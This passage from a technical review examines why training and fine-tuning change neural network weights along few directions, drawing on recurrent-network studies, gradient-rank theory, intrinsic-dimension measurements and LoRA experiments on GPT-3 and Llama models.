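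Three directions were enough to describe the weight change from the initial training well. The further updates, which let the network adapt to the force field and then readjust, formed a tensor of approximately rank two. This second phase resembles fine-tuning, because the network had to modify a skill it already had. In this analogy, the weights after the initial training are the pretrained weights, and the further updates are the $\Delta W$ of full fine-tuning. At least in this small network, unrestricted fine-tuning stayed within a few directions.

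Pellegrino and colleagues found that the three leading directions of the initial change explained about 80% of the variance in the later updates. They estimated the tensor rank of the two phases combined at four or five. On the question of growth, this is a small example of new learning mostly reusing directions from earlier learning, though the case favors reuse because both phases involved reaching, the second in a force field.

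These ranks come from explained variance, but the experiment shows that small weight changes can matter. The later updates noticeably changed the network's activity and enabled it to counteract the force, even though all of them together were smaller than the part of the initial weight change that the three leading directions left out. That leftover part may well be noise, but its small size does not prove that it is.

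Pellegrino and colleagues also trained networks from random starting weights on three other tasks, and again subtracted the starting weights before measuring the tensor rank. The explained variance leveled off at a tensor rank of one for deciding whether a noisy signal was positive or negative, three for delayed discrimination, and four for context-dependent decisions. Schuessler and colleagues had also found a few directions per task, though their networks needed six for delayed discrimination. They got that figure by truncating the change and testing the network, so it need not match the tensor rank of three.

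### Weights inferred from a monkey's motor cortex

The force-field task comes from experiments with monkeys, and Pellegrino and colleagues looked for the same structure in recordings from a macaque's motor and premotor cortex. In the main session, the recordings covered 303 neurons while the animal learned to reach in a force field. Because the recordings show the neurons' activity but not the strengths of the connections between them, they fitted a model network of 200 units to the recordings and examined the model's weights.

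They compared several versions of the model on stretches of data left out of the fitting. In the least restricted version, every weight could take a different value on every trial, which gives 29.6 million weights for 200 units and 740 trials. A version with five tensor components needs only 5,700 numbers to specify its weights, yet it predicted the left-out data about as well.

A static network, with the same weights on all trials, explained only about 5% less of the variance than the unrestricted model, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Most of the activity depended on which target the monkey was reaching for and on dynamics that did not change with learning. The five components captured most of the small remainder that changing weights could explain.

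A more basic reason to give this evidence less weight than the results from trained networks is that inferring connections from activity is an ill-posed problem, as Pellegrino and colleagues acknowledge. The data do not determine a single answer. Inputs from elsewhere in the brain could, in principle, produce any recorded activity even if the recorded neurons had no connections with one another. To get one answer, Pellegrino and colleagues assumed that the inputs were the same on every trial with the same target and condition. The model therefore had to fit any change in activity over the session with a change in weights, even if the real cause was a change in the inputs as the monkey learned.

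Even complete knowledge of a network's activity and inputs may not be enough to determine its weights. In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) constructed two linear networks with different weights but identical activity and output. Adding noise to the inputs did not reveal a difference either. The networks' behavior diverged only when they started to learn a new task, as the loss of one stalled for a while and the other's did not. Both networks had recurrent weights of rank one, so knowing that the weights have low rank does not remove the ambiguity.

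The comparison between models also has the same logical gap as the inference from LoRA to full fine-tuning. Five components are enough to describe the activity, but the connections in the monkey's brain may have changed in many more ways.

Pellegrino and colleagues tested the method on the activity of their own reach-trained network, whose weights they knew. The fit stopped improving at a tensor rank of five, in line with the direct analysis of the weights, and the inferred weights changed over learning in a similar way to the real ones. This suggests the method can recover the right structure when its assumptions hold, as they did in the simulation, but it is still unknown whether they hold in the motor cortex.

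### Modular addition

A single task can need many more directions than any of the laboratory tasks. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, trained a network of 256 tanh units to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 plus 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 4,000 passes through them, it also solved the pairs it had not seen.

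Rangamani then applied the SVD to each of the trained matrices and counted how many leading directions the network needed for 100% accuracy. It needed 32 of the recurrent matrix's 256 directions and 12 from each of the other three matrices, which bring the numbers into the network and read out the answer. When Rangamani kept only the remaining directions, accuracy fell to 0.885%, the same as guessing among 113 answers.

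The 12 directions can be explained by how the network represents numbers. Each number is like an hour on a clock face, and adding a number turns the hand. The hand's position is described by two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. The network uses six clocks that run at different speeds, which makes 12 coordinates, and in the readout matrix each pair of directions belongs mainly to one clock. Rangamani varied the share of number pairs in the training data and found between six and eight clocks, always with twice as many directions in the input and readout matrices. The recurrent matrix has no equally clear match between directions and clocks, so the figure of 32 remains unexplained.

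Even the 12 directions were more than necessary. Removing any one clock left accuracy at 99.4% or higher, and removing a particular pair of clocks left it at 100%. Eight directions can therefore be enough if they are the right eight, rather than the eight largest.

The 32 directions for modular addition are not directly comparable with the 2 to 10 that Schuessler and colleagues found, because Rangamani truncated the trained weights $W$, while Schuessler and colleagues truncated the change $\Delta W$. In the LSTM, the change needed ten directions and the trained weights needed more than 128. Truncating $W$ worked so well for modular addition that little of the random starting matrix $W_0$ seems to have mattered by the end of training. Rangamani trained with weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero and may have removed much of $W_0$. If so, $\Delta W$ would have a high rank because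 it would have to cancel $W_0$, even though the solution itself takes up only an eighth of the available directions.

The two studies also used different standards, since perfect accuracy on 113 possible answers is a stricter test than a 95% reduction in loss. Despite these reservations, the experiment shows that the number of directions depends on more than the length of a task's description. Modular addition can be defined in one line, but the network has to distinguish 113 numbers and combine any two of them correctly.

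### How later researchers used the result

Much of the later work assumes low rank. Ger and Barak cite Schuessler and colleagues as evidence that low-rank structure emerges through training, then develop a theory of learning for networks whose recurrent weights already have low rank before training. For a linear network with rank-one recurrent weights, they describe the whole course of learning with ten numbers, only four of which affect what the network does. *JEDI* (2026), a method for fitting recurrent networks to neural recordings, also restricts the weights to a low rank, because many different weight matrices could reproduce the same recorded activity. These are reasonable uses of the result, but they can't confirm it because they build in the low rank.

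Experiments with unrestricted weights are more informative, and they have begun to cover tasks beyond the original ones. Hawes and Nolan used reinforcement learning to train their position-tracking networks, which also had to choose actions and needed more than their leading directions to be accurate. They describe their study as extending earlier accounts of low-rank computation that were based on simpler tasks and constrained networks.

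The tasks in these experiments vary a good deal, and include reporting a sign, steering a hand, judging a sentence and adding numbers. But each network learned only one task, or one task and a variation on it, rather than several unrelated tasks.

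## Why gradient descent changes weights along few directions

Gradient descent computes every weight change from the activity entering a layer and an error signal, which measures how the loss would respond to a change in the layer's output. If either stays within a few dimensions throughout training, so does the weight change. There are good reasons to expect this in small laboratory tasks, but most of them weaken or fail in a language model.

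### Error signal times activity

Consider a layer that turns the activity vector $a$ into $y = Wa$. Raising the weight $W_{ij}$ by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ raises $y_i$ by $\epsilon a_j$. If $e_i$ is the sensitivity of the loss to $y_i$, the loss changes by $\epsilon e_i a_j$. For the whole matrix, this gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = e\,a^\top ,$$

a column times a row, so a single example produces a gradient of rank one. With many examples the contributions add up:

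$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_n e_n a_n^\top .$$

A recurrent network uses the same weights at every time step, so the sum runs over all time steps of all trials. In a language model, it runs over all tokens in the batch.

The rank of this sum cannot exceed the number of dimensions that the activity vectors span, and the same goes for the error signals. Suppose two examples have activities $(1, 0, 2)$ and $(2, 0, 4)$ and error signals $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 3)$. The second activity is twice the first, so

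$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\\6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The error signals point in different directions, but the gradient still has rank one.

Low-rank gradients keep $\Delta W$ at low rank only if their directions stay roughly the same during training, because $\Delta W$ is the sum of all the steps. A thousand rank-one steps in unrelated directions can add up to a matrix of rank 1,000.

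In a single linear layer, the activities are the training inputs, so they stay fixed throughout training. Balzano and colleagues analyze linear regression with $n$ examples and more than $n$ weights. Every step of gradient descent adds a linear combination of the $n$ inputs to the weights, so the weights can move in at most $n$ dimensions, however long training lasts. In a deep or recurrent network, the activities also depend on weights that change, so new directions can appear during training.

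### A linear network with one input and one output

To see how many directions the weights change along, Schuessler and colleagues removed the nonlinearity from their recurrent network and gave it a simple task. The input is constant at 1, and the output has to reach a target value $\hat z$ by the end of a long trial. The vector $m$ contains the weights from the input to the units, and $w$ contains the weights from the units to the output. Both vectors are random with a length of about one, and in a large network they are almost exactly perpendicular. Training changes only the recurrent weights.

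Given enough time, the activity settles at a fixed point, where the recurrent input and the external input together reproduce the current state. Up to a scale factor that cancels in the output, this state is $x^* = Wx^* + m$, which gives

$$x^* = (I-W)^{-1}m, \qquad z = w^\top (I-W)^{-1} m ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $z$ the output. With the loss $(\hat z - z)^2/2$, gradient descent in very small steps changes the weights at the rate

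$$\frac{dW}{d\tau} = (\hat z - z)\,\big[(I-W^\top)^{-1}w\big]\,\big[(I-W)^{-1}m\big]^\top .$$

The learning time $\tau$ is the step size times the number of steps. The last bracket is the settled activity, and the rest is the error signal with its sign reversed. The gradient therefore has rank one at every moment, and the rank of $\Delta W$ depends on how much these two vectors change direction during training.

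If the starting weights are zero, both inverses equal $I$ and the first update is proportional to $w m^\top$. This matrix takes activity along the input pattern and passes it on to the readout pattern, which is exactly the connection that the network lacks. After a few steps, $W \approx c\,w m^\top$ for some small $c$. The activity is now $m + cw$ and the error signal points along $w + cm$, so the next update is proportional to

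$$(w + cm)(m + cw)^\top = w m^\top + c\,(w w^\top + m m^\top) + c^2\, m w^\top .$$

This expression still contains only the vectors $w$ and $m$. Further updates only recombine them, so the rank of $\Delta W$ never exceeds two, however many units the network has.

Even the second of these two directions barely develops. Up to the second power of $\tau$, the accumulated change is still a single outer product of two slightly rotated vectors. A second direction first appears with the third power:

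$$s_1 = \hat z\left[\tau - \frac{\tau^2}{2} + \Big(1 + \frac{7}{2}\hat z^2\Big)\frac{\tau^3}{6}\right], \qquad s_2 = \frac{\hat z^3 \tau^3}{12} .$$

The first singular value initially grows in proportion to $\tau$ and the second in proportion to $\tau^3$. A tenth of the way through training, the second has reached only a thousandth of its final size.

Learning stops when the output reaches the target, because the factor $(\hat z - z)$ multiplies the whole update. To the same order, the output is

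$$z = \hat z\left[\tau - \frac{\tau^2}{2} + (1 + 8\hat z^2)\frac{\tau^3}{6}\right].$$

For a target of 0.5, this expression equals 0.5 at $\tau = 1$. The singular values at that time are about 0.41 and 0.01.

These figures are approximate because the expansions omit all powers above the third. With zero starting weights, the equations also have an exact solution, in which training ends with singular values of about 0.43 and 0.006. For a target of 2, they are about 0.85 and 0.05. The second value stays below a tenth of the first, however large the target. In simulations with 1,024 units, Schuessler and colleagues could truncate $\Delta W$ to rank one without raising the loss.

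With random starting weights, the rank of $\Delta W$ is no longer limited to two. The first update still has rank one, but $W_0$ now transforms the vectors $w$ and $m$, and each later update can add a new combination. The argument about timing still holds because the second singular value still grows only with the cube of learning time, although $W_0$ makes learning faster overall. So $\Delta W$ is low-rank in these networks because training ends early, even though other directions were available.

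Some tasks need those extra directions. Schuessler and colleagues trained a linear network to produce a steady oscillation, using the same vector for input and output. When the weights started at zero, gradient descent could change them only along this vector. Learning failed because an oscillation needs at least two directions, so that activity can rotate from one into the other. With random starting weights, the network learned to oscillate.

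The simple task had a constant input and fixed input and output weights. *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues, 2025) removed both restrictions. All the weights of a linear network were trained to produce a running total of random noise that gradually forgets old values. A single trial's gradient then sums contributions from many moments, so it could have a high rank.

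Early in training, if the starting weights are small, the input and readout vectors each grow at a rate proportional to the other. Their sum grows exponentially while their difference shrinks, so they soon point in the same direction. The recurrent weights grow along the outer product of this direction with itself, and two numbers are then enough to describe learning. When Bordelon and colleagues replaced the running total with a damped oscillation, a linked pair of strong modes grew instead of one. In both cases the task determined how many directions emerged. This account does not apply to large starting weights, because the network could then improve its output while its recurrent dynamics hardly changed.

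### Bounds for more general networks

Pellegrino and colleagues derived limits that do not depend on one particular task. They use the adjoint, which is the error signal followed backward through time. For the simplest recurrent rule, $x_{t+1} = W\phi(x_t) + \text{input}_t$, the error signal at one step comes from the error signal at the next:

$$e_t = \phi'(x_t) \odot \big(W^\top e_{t+1}\big), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_t e_{t+1}\,\phi(x_t)^\top .$$

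Here $\phi'$ is the slope of the squashing function and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The backward pass starts from the output errors. If the network has only $d$ outputs, the final error signal is a combination of $d$ readout vectors, apart from the entry-by-entry factor.

Let $A$ be the matrix whose columns are the activities at successive time steps, and $E$ the matrix of the corresponding error signals. For the $r$-th singular value, written $s_r$, they showed that

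$$s_r(\nabla_W L) \le \min\big\{\, s_1(E)\,s_r(A),\; s_1(A)\,s_r(E) \,\big\}.$$

The gradient's singular values fall steeply if those of either the activity or the error signals do. Suppose the activity has singular values 100, 10, 1 and 0.1, and the error signals have 5, 4, 3 and 2. The gradient's first singular value could be as large as 500, but its fourth can be at most $5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$.

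This bound holds for any starting weights and for nonlinear networks. Whether it implies low rank depends on how fast the values in the two lists fall. Pellegrino and colleagues simulated random networks with two inputs and two outputs and found that both lists fell roughly exponentially, even when the weights had full rank and the activity was chaotic. The list for the error signals tended to fall fastest with smooth squashing functions such as tanh.

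The gradient can be even simpler, because an activity pattern and an error pattern contribute much to it only if they are strong at the same times. If one is strong only early in the trial and the other only late, their product adds little.

Averaging gradients over many trials weakens the guarantee of low rank. If each of 100 trials gives a gradient of rank two, the average gradient can have rank 200. The average stays low-rank if the gradients lie along similar directions, as one would expect when the trials are variations on one short task.

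For linear networks, Pellegrino and colleagues could limit the rank for the whole course of training. Suppose the starting weights have rank $R$ and the network has $m$ inputs and $d$ outputs (here $m$ is a number rather than the input vector). The starting matrix supplies $R$ column patterns and $R$ row patterns. Activity can enter only along the $m$ input vectors, and error signals only along the $d$ readout vectors. Every update combines these vectors, and adding it to $W$ introduces no new ones. The rank can therefore never exceed

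$$2R + m + d .$$

With $R = 3$ and $m = d = 2$, the bound is 10, and the ranks in the simulation were much lower, ignoring negligible singular values. With $R = 0$, one input and one output, the bound is 2, as in the two-vector derivation. Because the vectors stay the same throughout training, the tensor rank is also bounded by the square of the matrix rank bound.

The formula gives a linear limit of 4 directions for the flip-flop task, 5 for context-dependent decisions and 3 for delayed discrimination. In the nonlinear laboratory networks that started without recurrent weights, Schuessler and colleagues needed 2, 4 and 6 directions, respectively, to bring the loss to zero. Delayed discrimination therefore needed twice as many directions as the linear limit.

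Nonlinearity can explain the excess, because a squashing function can bend a line into a curve that takes up more dimensions. For example, a state along the pattern $(1, 2)$ might have strength 0.1 at one moment and 1 at another. After tanh, the activities are about $(0.10, 0.20)$ and $(0.76, 0.96)$, which are no longer multiples of each other. The Adam optimizer can also add directions, since it rescales the step for each weight separately. So the number of channels gives a reason to expect low rank in these networks, but not a strict limit on the rank.

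### Learning in networks that already have low rank

A recurrent matrix of rank one still leaves room for complicated learning. Ger and Barak studied networks with the recurrent matrix $u v^\top$, an input vector $m$ and a readout vector $w$, and trained all four vectors. In a linear network of this kind, the output depends only on four overlaps, which are the dot products

$$w\cdot m, \quad w\cdot u, \quad v\cdot m, \quad v\cdot u .$$

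The first measures how much of the input reaches the output directly. The second measures how strongly the recurrent pattern drives the output, the third how strongly the input drives that pattern, and the fourth how well the pattern sustains itself. Ger and Barak call these overlaps loss-visible. Six more quantities ($m\cdot u$, $w\cdot v$ and the squared lengths of the four vectors) are loss-invisible. They don't affect the current output, but they do affect how it changes with training.

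The readout vector shows why. One can add a component to $w$ that is perpendicular to the other three vectors. The network's activity never points in that direction, so the output stays the same. But the error signal travels back along the whole of $w$, and training will start to push $m$ and $u$ in the new direction. The output then responds faster than before. The same effect appears in the equation for a single overlap. If $g_{wu}$ is the sensitivity of the loss to $w\cdot u$, and likewise for the others, then, up to a constant,

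$$\frac{d(w\cdot u)}{d\tau} = -\Big[\big(|w|^2 + |u|^2\big)\,g_{wu} + (m\cdot u)\,g_{wm} + (w\cdot v)\,g_{vu}\Big].$$

The sensitivities depend only on visible overlaps, but every one of them is multiplied by an invisible quantity.

Ger and Barak also tested whether invisible overlaps preserve a record of earlier training. They trained a linear network on one task, then a second, then the first again. With plain gradient descent in small steps, all ten quantities returned to their earlier values. A combination of the four vectors stays constant during this kind of training, which links the invisible overlaps to the visible ones. Adding noise to the training targets or using Adam removed this link.

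In nonlinear networks, the squashing depends on the overall size of the activity, so $m \cdot u$ and the lengths of $m$ and $u$ also become visible. Ger and Barak simulated ten pairs of such networks. In each pair, one network learned the flip-flop task and the other learned to integrate a stimulus, then both learned the same third task. When Ger and Barak added a little noise to the overlaps, a classifier could still tell from the invisible ones which task a network had learned first, but it did no better than chance with the visible ones.

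Low rank therefore makes learning easier to describe, but the description still needs more than one number per direction. With one input and one output, a rank-one network has ten overlaps, a rank-five network has 78, and a rank-ten network has 253. Ger and Barak's theory assumes low rank rather than deriving it. For nonlinear networks, it also assumes that the entries of the vectors keep a bell-shaped distribution, which fails with large learning rates or Adam.

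### Which premises survive in a language model

A language model with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens has about 100,000 outputs. If its layers are 4,096 units wide, the linear formula gives

$$2R + m + d > 100{,}000 ,$$

while a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix cannot have a rank above 4,096 in any case. The bound is no restriction at all. Pellegrino and colleagues proved it for linear recurrent networks, so a transformer lies outside its scope anyway, but the obstacle is more basic than that. The backward pass starts from combinations of 100,000 readout vectors, which can fill all 4,096 dimensions. If the weight change in a language model has low rank, there must be another cause.

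The activity could have few dimensions even though the output has many. All the texts in a narrow fine-tuning dataset may produce similar activity, which would confine the gradient to a few directions whatever the errors were. A very small dataset also limits the gradient's rank. One pass through eight texts of 20 tokens, or 160 positions, gives a gradient of rank at most 160. But the activities change as the model trains, and a large fine-tuning dataset has far more than 4,096 tokens. Low-dimensional activity is a reasonable hypothesis for narrow tasks, but one would have to check it layer by layer. The results on small recurrent networks provide no evidence about it.

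Error signals can also have few dimensions when the fine-tuning task has few possible answers. If the model chooses only between "yes" and "no", any excess probability on one answer is missing from the other. The error signal that leaves the readout then always points along the difference between the two readout vectors, so it has one dimension. In earlier layers, however, the signal's path back from the output depends on the text, so the same output error can arrive in a different direction for each token. This spreading, or simply noise, could explain why *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found weight changes of high effective rank after full fine-tuning on a task with only a few possible answers.

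Early stopping can keep the rank low even in a model with many outputs, provided that a few directions develop first and remove most of the error. This can happen in fine-tuning, where the pretrained model may already be close to solving the task. It is less plausible in pretraining, because a model that predicts varied text never reaches zero loss, so some error always remains to drive further changes. If early stopping keeps the rank low, longer training on more varied data should raise it. The rise that Biderman and colleagues measured fits this prediction, although accumulating noise could also raise the rank.

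The theory of deep linear networks gives a more detailed version of this argument. These networks multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinearity in between. They can only compute what a single matrix could, but they learn differently, because each matrix scales the gradient of the others. Take a two-layer network that has to learn two independent patterns with strengths 4 and 1. If each pattern starts with a weight of 0.01 in both layers, the weight $q$ of a pattern with strength $s$ grows as

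$$\frac{dq}{d\tau} = q\,(s - q^2) .$$

At first this is exponential growth at rate $s$. By $\tau = 1.7$, the network has learned about 95% of the stronger pattern and only 0.3% of the weaker one. Stopping at that point leaves a weight change of nearly rank one, though further training will eventually add the second pattern. If a task contains many patterns of similar strength, many of them will grow at once, and stopping early will not produce a low-rank change.

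Balzano and colleagues also present a theorem that covers every step of training. If a deep linear network has to learn a $D \times D$ target matrix of rank $r$, gradient descent individually adjusts at most $2r$ directions in each weight matrix. The other $D - 2r$ directions keep their patterns and all have the same strength. For example, with $D = 30$ and $r = 3$, the part of the first gradient that contains the target has rank three, so it has no effect on 27 dimensions of input patterns or on 27 dimensions of output patterns. Once the starting weights have matched inputs to outputs, these two sets overlap in at least $27 + 27 - 30 = 24$ dimensions, so at most six directions need to change individually.

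The theorem assumes squared error, uncorrelated inputs, starting matrices that stretch all directions equally, and a low-rank target. Nobody has shown that predicting the next token amounts to fitting such a target. For a width of 4,096, the theorem places no limit on the weight change once the target's rank reaches 2,048. Balzano and colleagues describe the theory as "almost entirely limited to the setting of deep linear networks".

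Training also changes weights mostly along a few directions in nonlinear networks, including a vision transformer. As these networks learned to recognize handwritten digits or small photographs, a small share of the singular values of the weight change grew and the rest stayed small. So neither nonlinearity nor the transformer design rules out a low-rank change. But both datasets have only ten categories, and the measurements come from the next-to-last layer, where error signals have passed through little of the network. These conditions favor low-dimensional errors, and next-token prediction does not share them.

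| Premise | Small laboratory networks | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is a sum of error signals times activities | Holds exactly | Holds exactly for each weight matrix |
| There are few inputs and outputs | Holds by design | Fails for next-token prediction; the output side can hold for tasks with few answers |
| Activity stays in few dimensions | Held approximately in simulations | Untested by these theories; plausible for narrow data |
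| Error signals stay in few dimensions | Held approximately in simulations | No general reason to expect it, especially far from the output |
| Starting weights are zero or have low rank | Fails in most of the experiments | Fails |
| A few directions remove most of the error before others grow | Shown for a linear network on one task | Plausible for short fine-tuning, doubtful for pretraining |
| The network is linear | Fails | Fails |
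| The target has low rank | Plausible for simple tasks | Unknown |

The rank can still be low when a premise fails. The laboratory networks were nonlinear and mostly started from full-rank weights, but a few directions were enough for their tasks. The theory does not predict whether the rank will be low or high for a language model.

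## Intrinsic dimension and LoRA: how small a change can be enough

Experiments can set an upper limit on how much a language model's weights must change to learn a new task, though we can't derive the amount from theory. Researchers allow only a small set of possible changes and check whether training still succeeds. They first tried random directions, then low-rank matrices, and by 2026 they had reduced the number of trainable values to 13.

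### Training along random directions

The random-subspace method of Li and colleagues (2018) trains only the $d$ numbers in $z$, where $\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$. The goal is to find the smallest $d$ that reaches 90% of ordinary performance. Each column of $P$ has length one, and the network starts at $\theta_0$ because $z$ starts at zero. Each training step computes the gradient for all the weights, multiplies it by $P^\top$ to get the gradient for $z$, and updates $z$.

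A network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 coordinates to recognize handwritten digits at this standard. The trained network fits into 3.2 kilobytes instead of 793, because a computer can regenerate $\theta_0$ and $P$ from their random seeds. Other tasks gave very different numbers:

| Task | Type of network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
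| Handwritten digits | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| Handwritten digits with random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| Small photographs, 10 categories | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| Small photographs, 10 categories | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet photographs | Convolutional | 1,248,424 | Over 500,000 |
| Balancing a pole | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| Making a simulated humanoid walk | Fully connected | 166,673 | 700 |
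| Playing Pong from the screen | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |

For the small photographs, the standard was an accuracy of only 50%.

Li and colleagues shuffled the labels of 50,000 images, so the network had no rule to learn and had to memorize each label. It needed 3.8 coordinates per label. A choice among ten digits contains 3.3 bits, so each coordinate stored less than one bit. With the correct labels, a network of the same shape needed only about 750 coordinates in total. The size of the necessary change therefore depends heavily on whether the examples follow a common rule.

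A random subspace also uses a small number of parameters inefficiently. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) compared it with pruning, which deletes the smallest weights of a trained network and retrains the others. Pruned networks often reached a low loss with fewer parameters than random-subspace training needed. The estimated intrinsic dimension also changed with the tolerance and the optimizer, so it partly reflects the search procedure.

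### A few hundred coordinates for a pretrained model

In 2020, Aghajanyan and colleagues applied the method to fine-tuning by using pretrained weights as $\theta_0$. Storage was a practical obstacle, because a dense $P$ with 1,000 columns would take up 1.42 terabytes for RoBERTa-Large. They replaced it with a product of structured matrices, the Fastfood transform, which a computer can apply without storing $P$. In a second version, they also gave each layer $i$ a trainable scale $\lambda_i$:

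$$\theta_i = \theta_{0,i} + \lambda_i\,(Pz)_i .$$

The scales count toward the budget of $d$ numbers, and they let training concentrate the change in the layers where it helps most. With this version, Aghajanyan and colleagues measured two tasks, judging whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC, about 3,700 training examples) and whether two questions do (QQP, about 363,000):

| Model | Coordinates for MRPC | Coordinates for QQP |
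|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

QQP has almost a hundred times as many examples, yet RoBERTa-Base needed no more coordinates for it and RoBERTa-Large needed fewer than four times as many. We would expect this if the examples mostly teach the same rule. Aghajanyan and colleagues also tracked how many coordinates six tasks needed as they pretrained a new RoBERTa-Base. Throughout pretraining, easier tasks such as judging the sentiment of Yelp reviews needed fewer coordinates than ANLI, a difficult test of inference.

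The figure of 207 depends on the 90% standard. Full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-Large reaches about 91% accuracy on MRPC, according to the results that Hu and colleagues cite, so the restricted model only has to reach about 82%. Hu and colleagues came within a point of full fine-tuning with LoRA, but they trained about 800,000 numbers. The last few points of accuracy may require many more trained numbers, or LoRA may use more than it needs. The two studies are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

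### How LoRA finds its directions

LoRA restricts the rank of each matrix's change instead of the total number of coordinates. It writes the change as a product $\Delta W = BA$, which has $r(d + k)$ trainable numbers. The entries of $A$ start out random and those of $B$ start at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one.

This start also determines the first steps of training. Let $G$ be the gradient that full fine-tuning would use for the matrix. Leaving out the constant factor $\alpha/r$, the gradients for the two thin matrices are

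$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = G A^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = B^\top G .$$

Since $B$ is zero, the gradient for $A$ is zero as well, and only $B$ moves. After one step of plain gradient descent, the weight change is

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, G A^\top A .$$

$B$ starts at zero, so at first only $B$ changes. Its gradient is the full gradient restricted to the $r$ random input patterns in the rows of $A$, so LoRA begins much like the random-subspace method. Once $B$ is no longer zero, $A$ starts to change too, and training can turn the input patterns toward more useful directions.

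Adding $BA$ to the pretrained weights after training lets the adapted model run as fast as the original. Much of LoRA's popularity comes from how much it reduces memory and storage. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With rank-four adapters on the query and value matrices, each adapted version took 35 megabytes to store.

### Rank one on GPT-3

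Hu and colleagues varied the rank on WikiSQL, where the model writes database queries, and MultiNLI, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives accuracy in percent. Random variation between runs was about 0.5 points on WikiSQL and 0.1 on MultiNLI.

| Task | Adapted matrices | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL | Query | 68.8 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
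| WikiSQL | Query and value | 73.4 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 73.5 |
| WikiSQL | All four attention matrices | 74.1 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.9 |
| MultiNLI | Query | 90.7 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| MultiNLI | Query and value | 91.3 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 91.6 | 91.4 |
| MultiNLI | All four attention matrices | 91.2 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 91.4 |

On WikiSQL, the choice of which matrices to adapt mattered far more than the rank of the adapters. Full fine-tuning reached 73.8% on WikiSQL and 89.5% on MultiNLI, where every LoRA run in the table beat it. But full fine-tuning can make any change that LoRA can, so its lower score must come from how training went, for example from overfitting or the choice of settings. Matching its score is therefore a weaker standard than matching the best that full fine-tuning could achieve.

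Raising the rank of the changes to the attention matrices alone did not lift GPT-3 above the plateau near 74% on WikiSQL, but accuracy rose to 75.0% at rank 8 and 76.2% at rank 64 when Hu and colleagues also trained 12 special tokens inserted into the prompt. Rank one was not always best for smaller models either. GPT-2 Medium, trained to turn data about restaurants into sentences, did best at ranks between 4 and 16, depending on the measure.

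Hu and colleagues based their comparison of rank-8 and rank-64 adapters on the input directions from the SVD of each $A$. With the first $i$ directions of one adapter as the columns of $U_i$ and the first $j$ of the other as the columns of $V_j$, the overlap is

$$\varphi(i,j) = \frac{\lVert U_i^\top V_j \rVert_F^2}{\min(i,j)} ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the smaller set of directions lies entirely within the larger one, and 0 if the two sets are perpendicular. For single directions, it equals the squared cosine of the angle between them. The leading directions of the two adapters had an overlap above 0.5, so the angle was less than 45 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 12,288 dimensions would have an average overlap of 1/12,288.

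Two rank-64 adapters with different random starts also shared some directions, more for the query matrices than for the value matrices. This fits the WikiSQL results, where adapters on the query matrices alone improved up to rank four. The directions that differ from run to run may still be useful rather than noise, if many different directions would work equally well. Deleting them from the rank-64 adapter and testing the model again would have tested this more directly.

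In these experiments, a rank-one change to well-chosen weight matrices was enough for GPT-3 to match full fine-tuning on two tasks with short answers. This doesn't show what rank is enough in general, because the two tasks required the model to learn little that was new.

### When the dataset outgrows the adapter

In 2025, Thinking Machines tested LoRA on broader data, using models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and ranks from 1 to 512. The datasets were Tulu3, which is for training models to follow instructions, and OpenThoughts3, which contains worked reasoning. For each rank and for full fine-tuning, Thinking Machines tried a range of learning rates and kept the best result at each training step. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, so comparing them at the same rate would have been unfair to one of them.

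High-rank adapters learned about as fast as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. They kept improving, but each further improvement took more training. Thinking Machines interprets this as the adapter running out of capacity. Because adapters of all ranks improve at nearly the same rate early in training, a short run can make rank one look sufficient when a longer run would not.

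A rough calculation shows when capacity could become a problem. Thinking Machines cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li that a network can store about two bits per parameter, and estimates that typical text carries about one bit of information per token. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-one adapter on all the weight matrices has about 3 million parameters, so it could store the information in about 6 million tokens. A rank-256 adapter has about 700 million parameters and could store the information in about 1.4 billion tokens.

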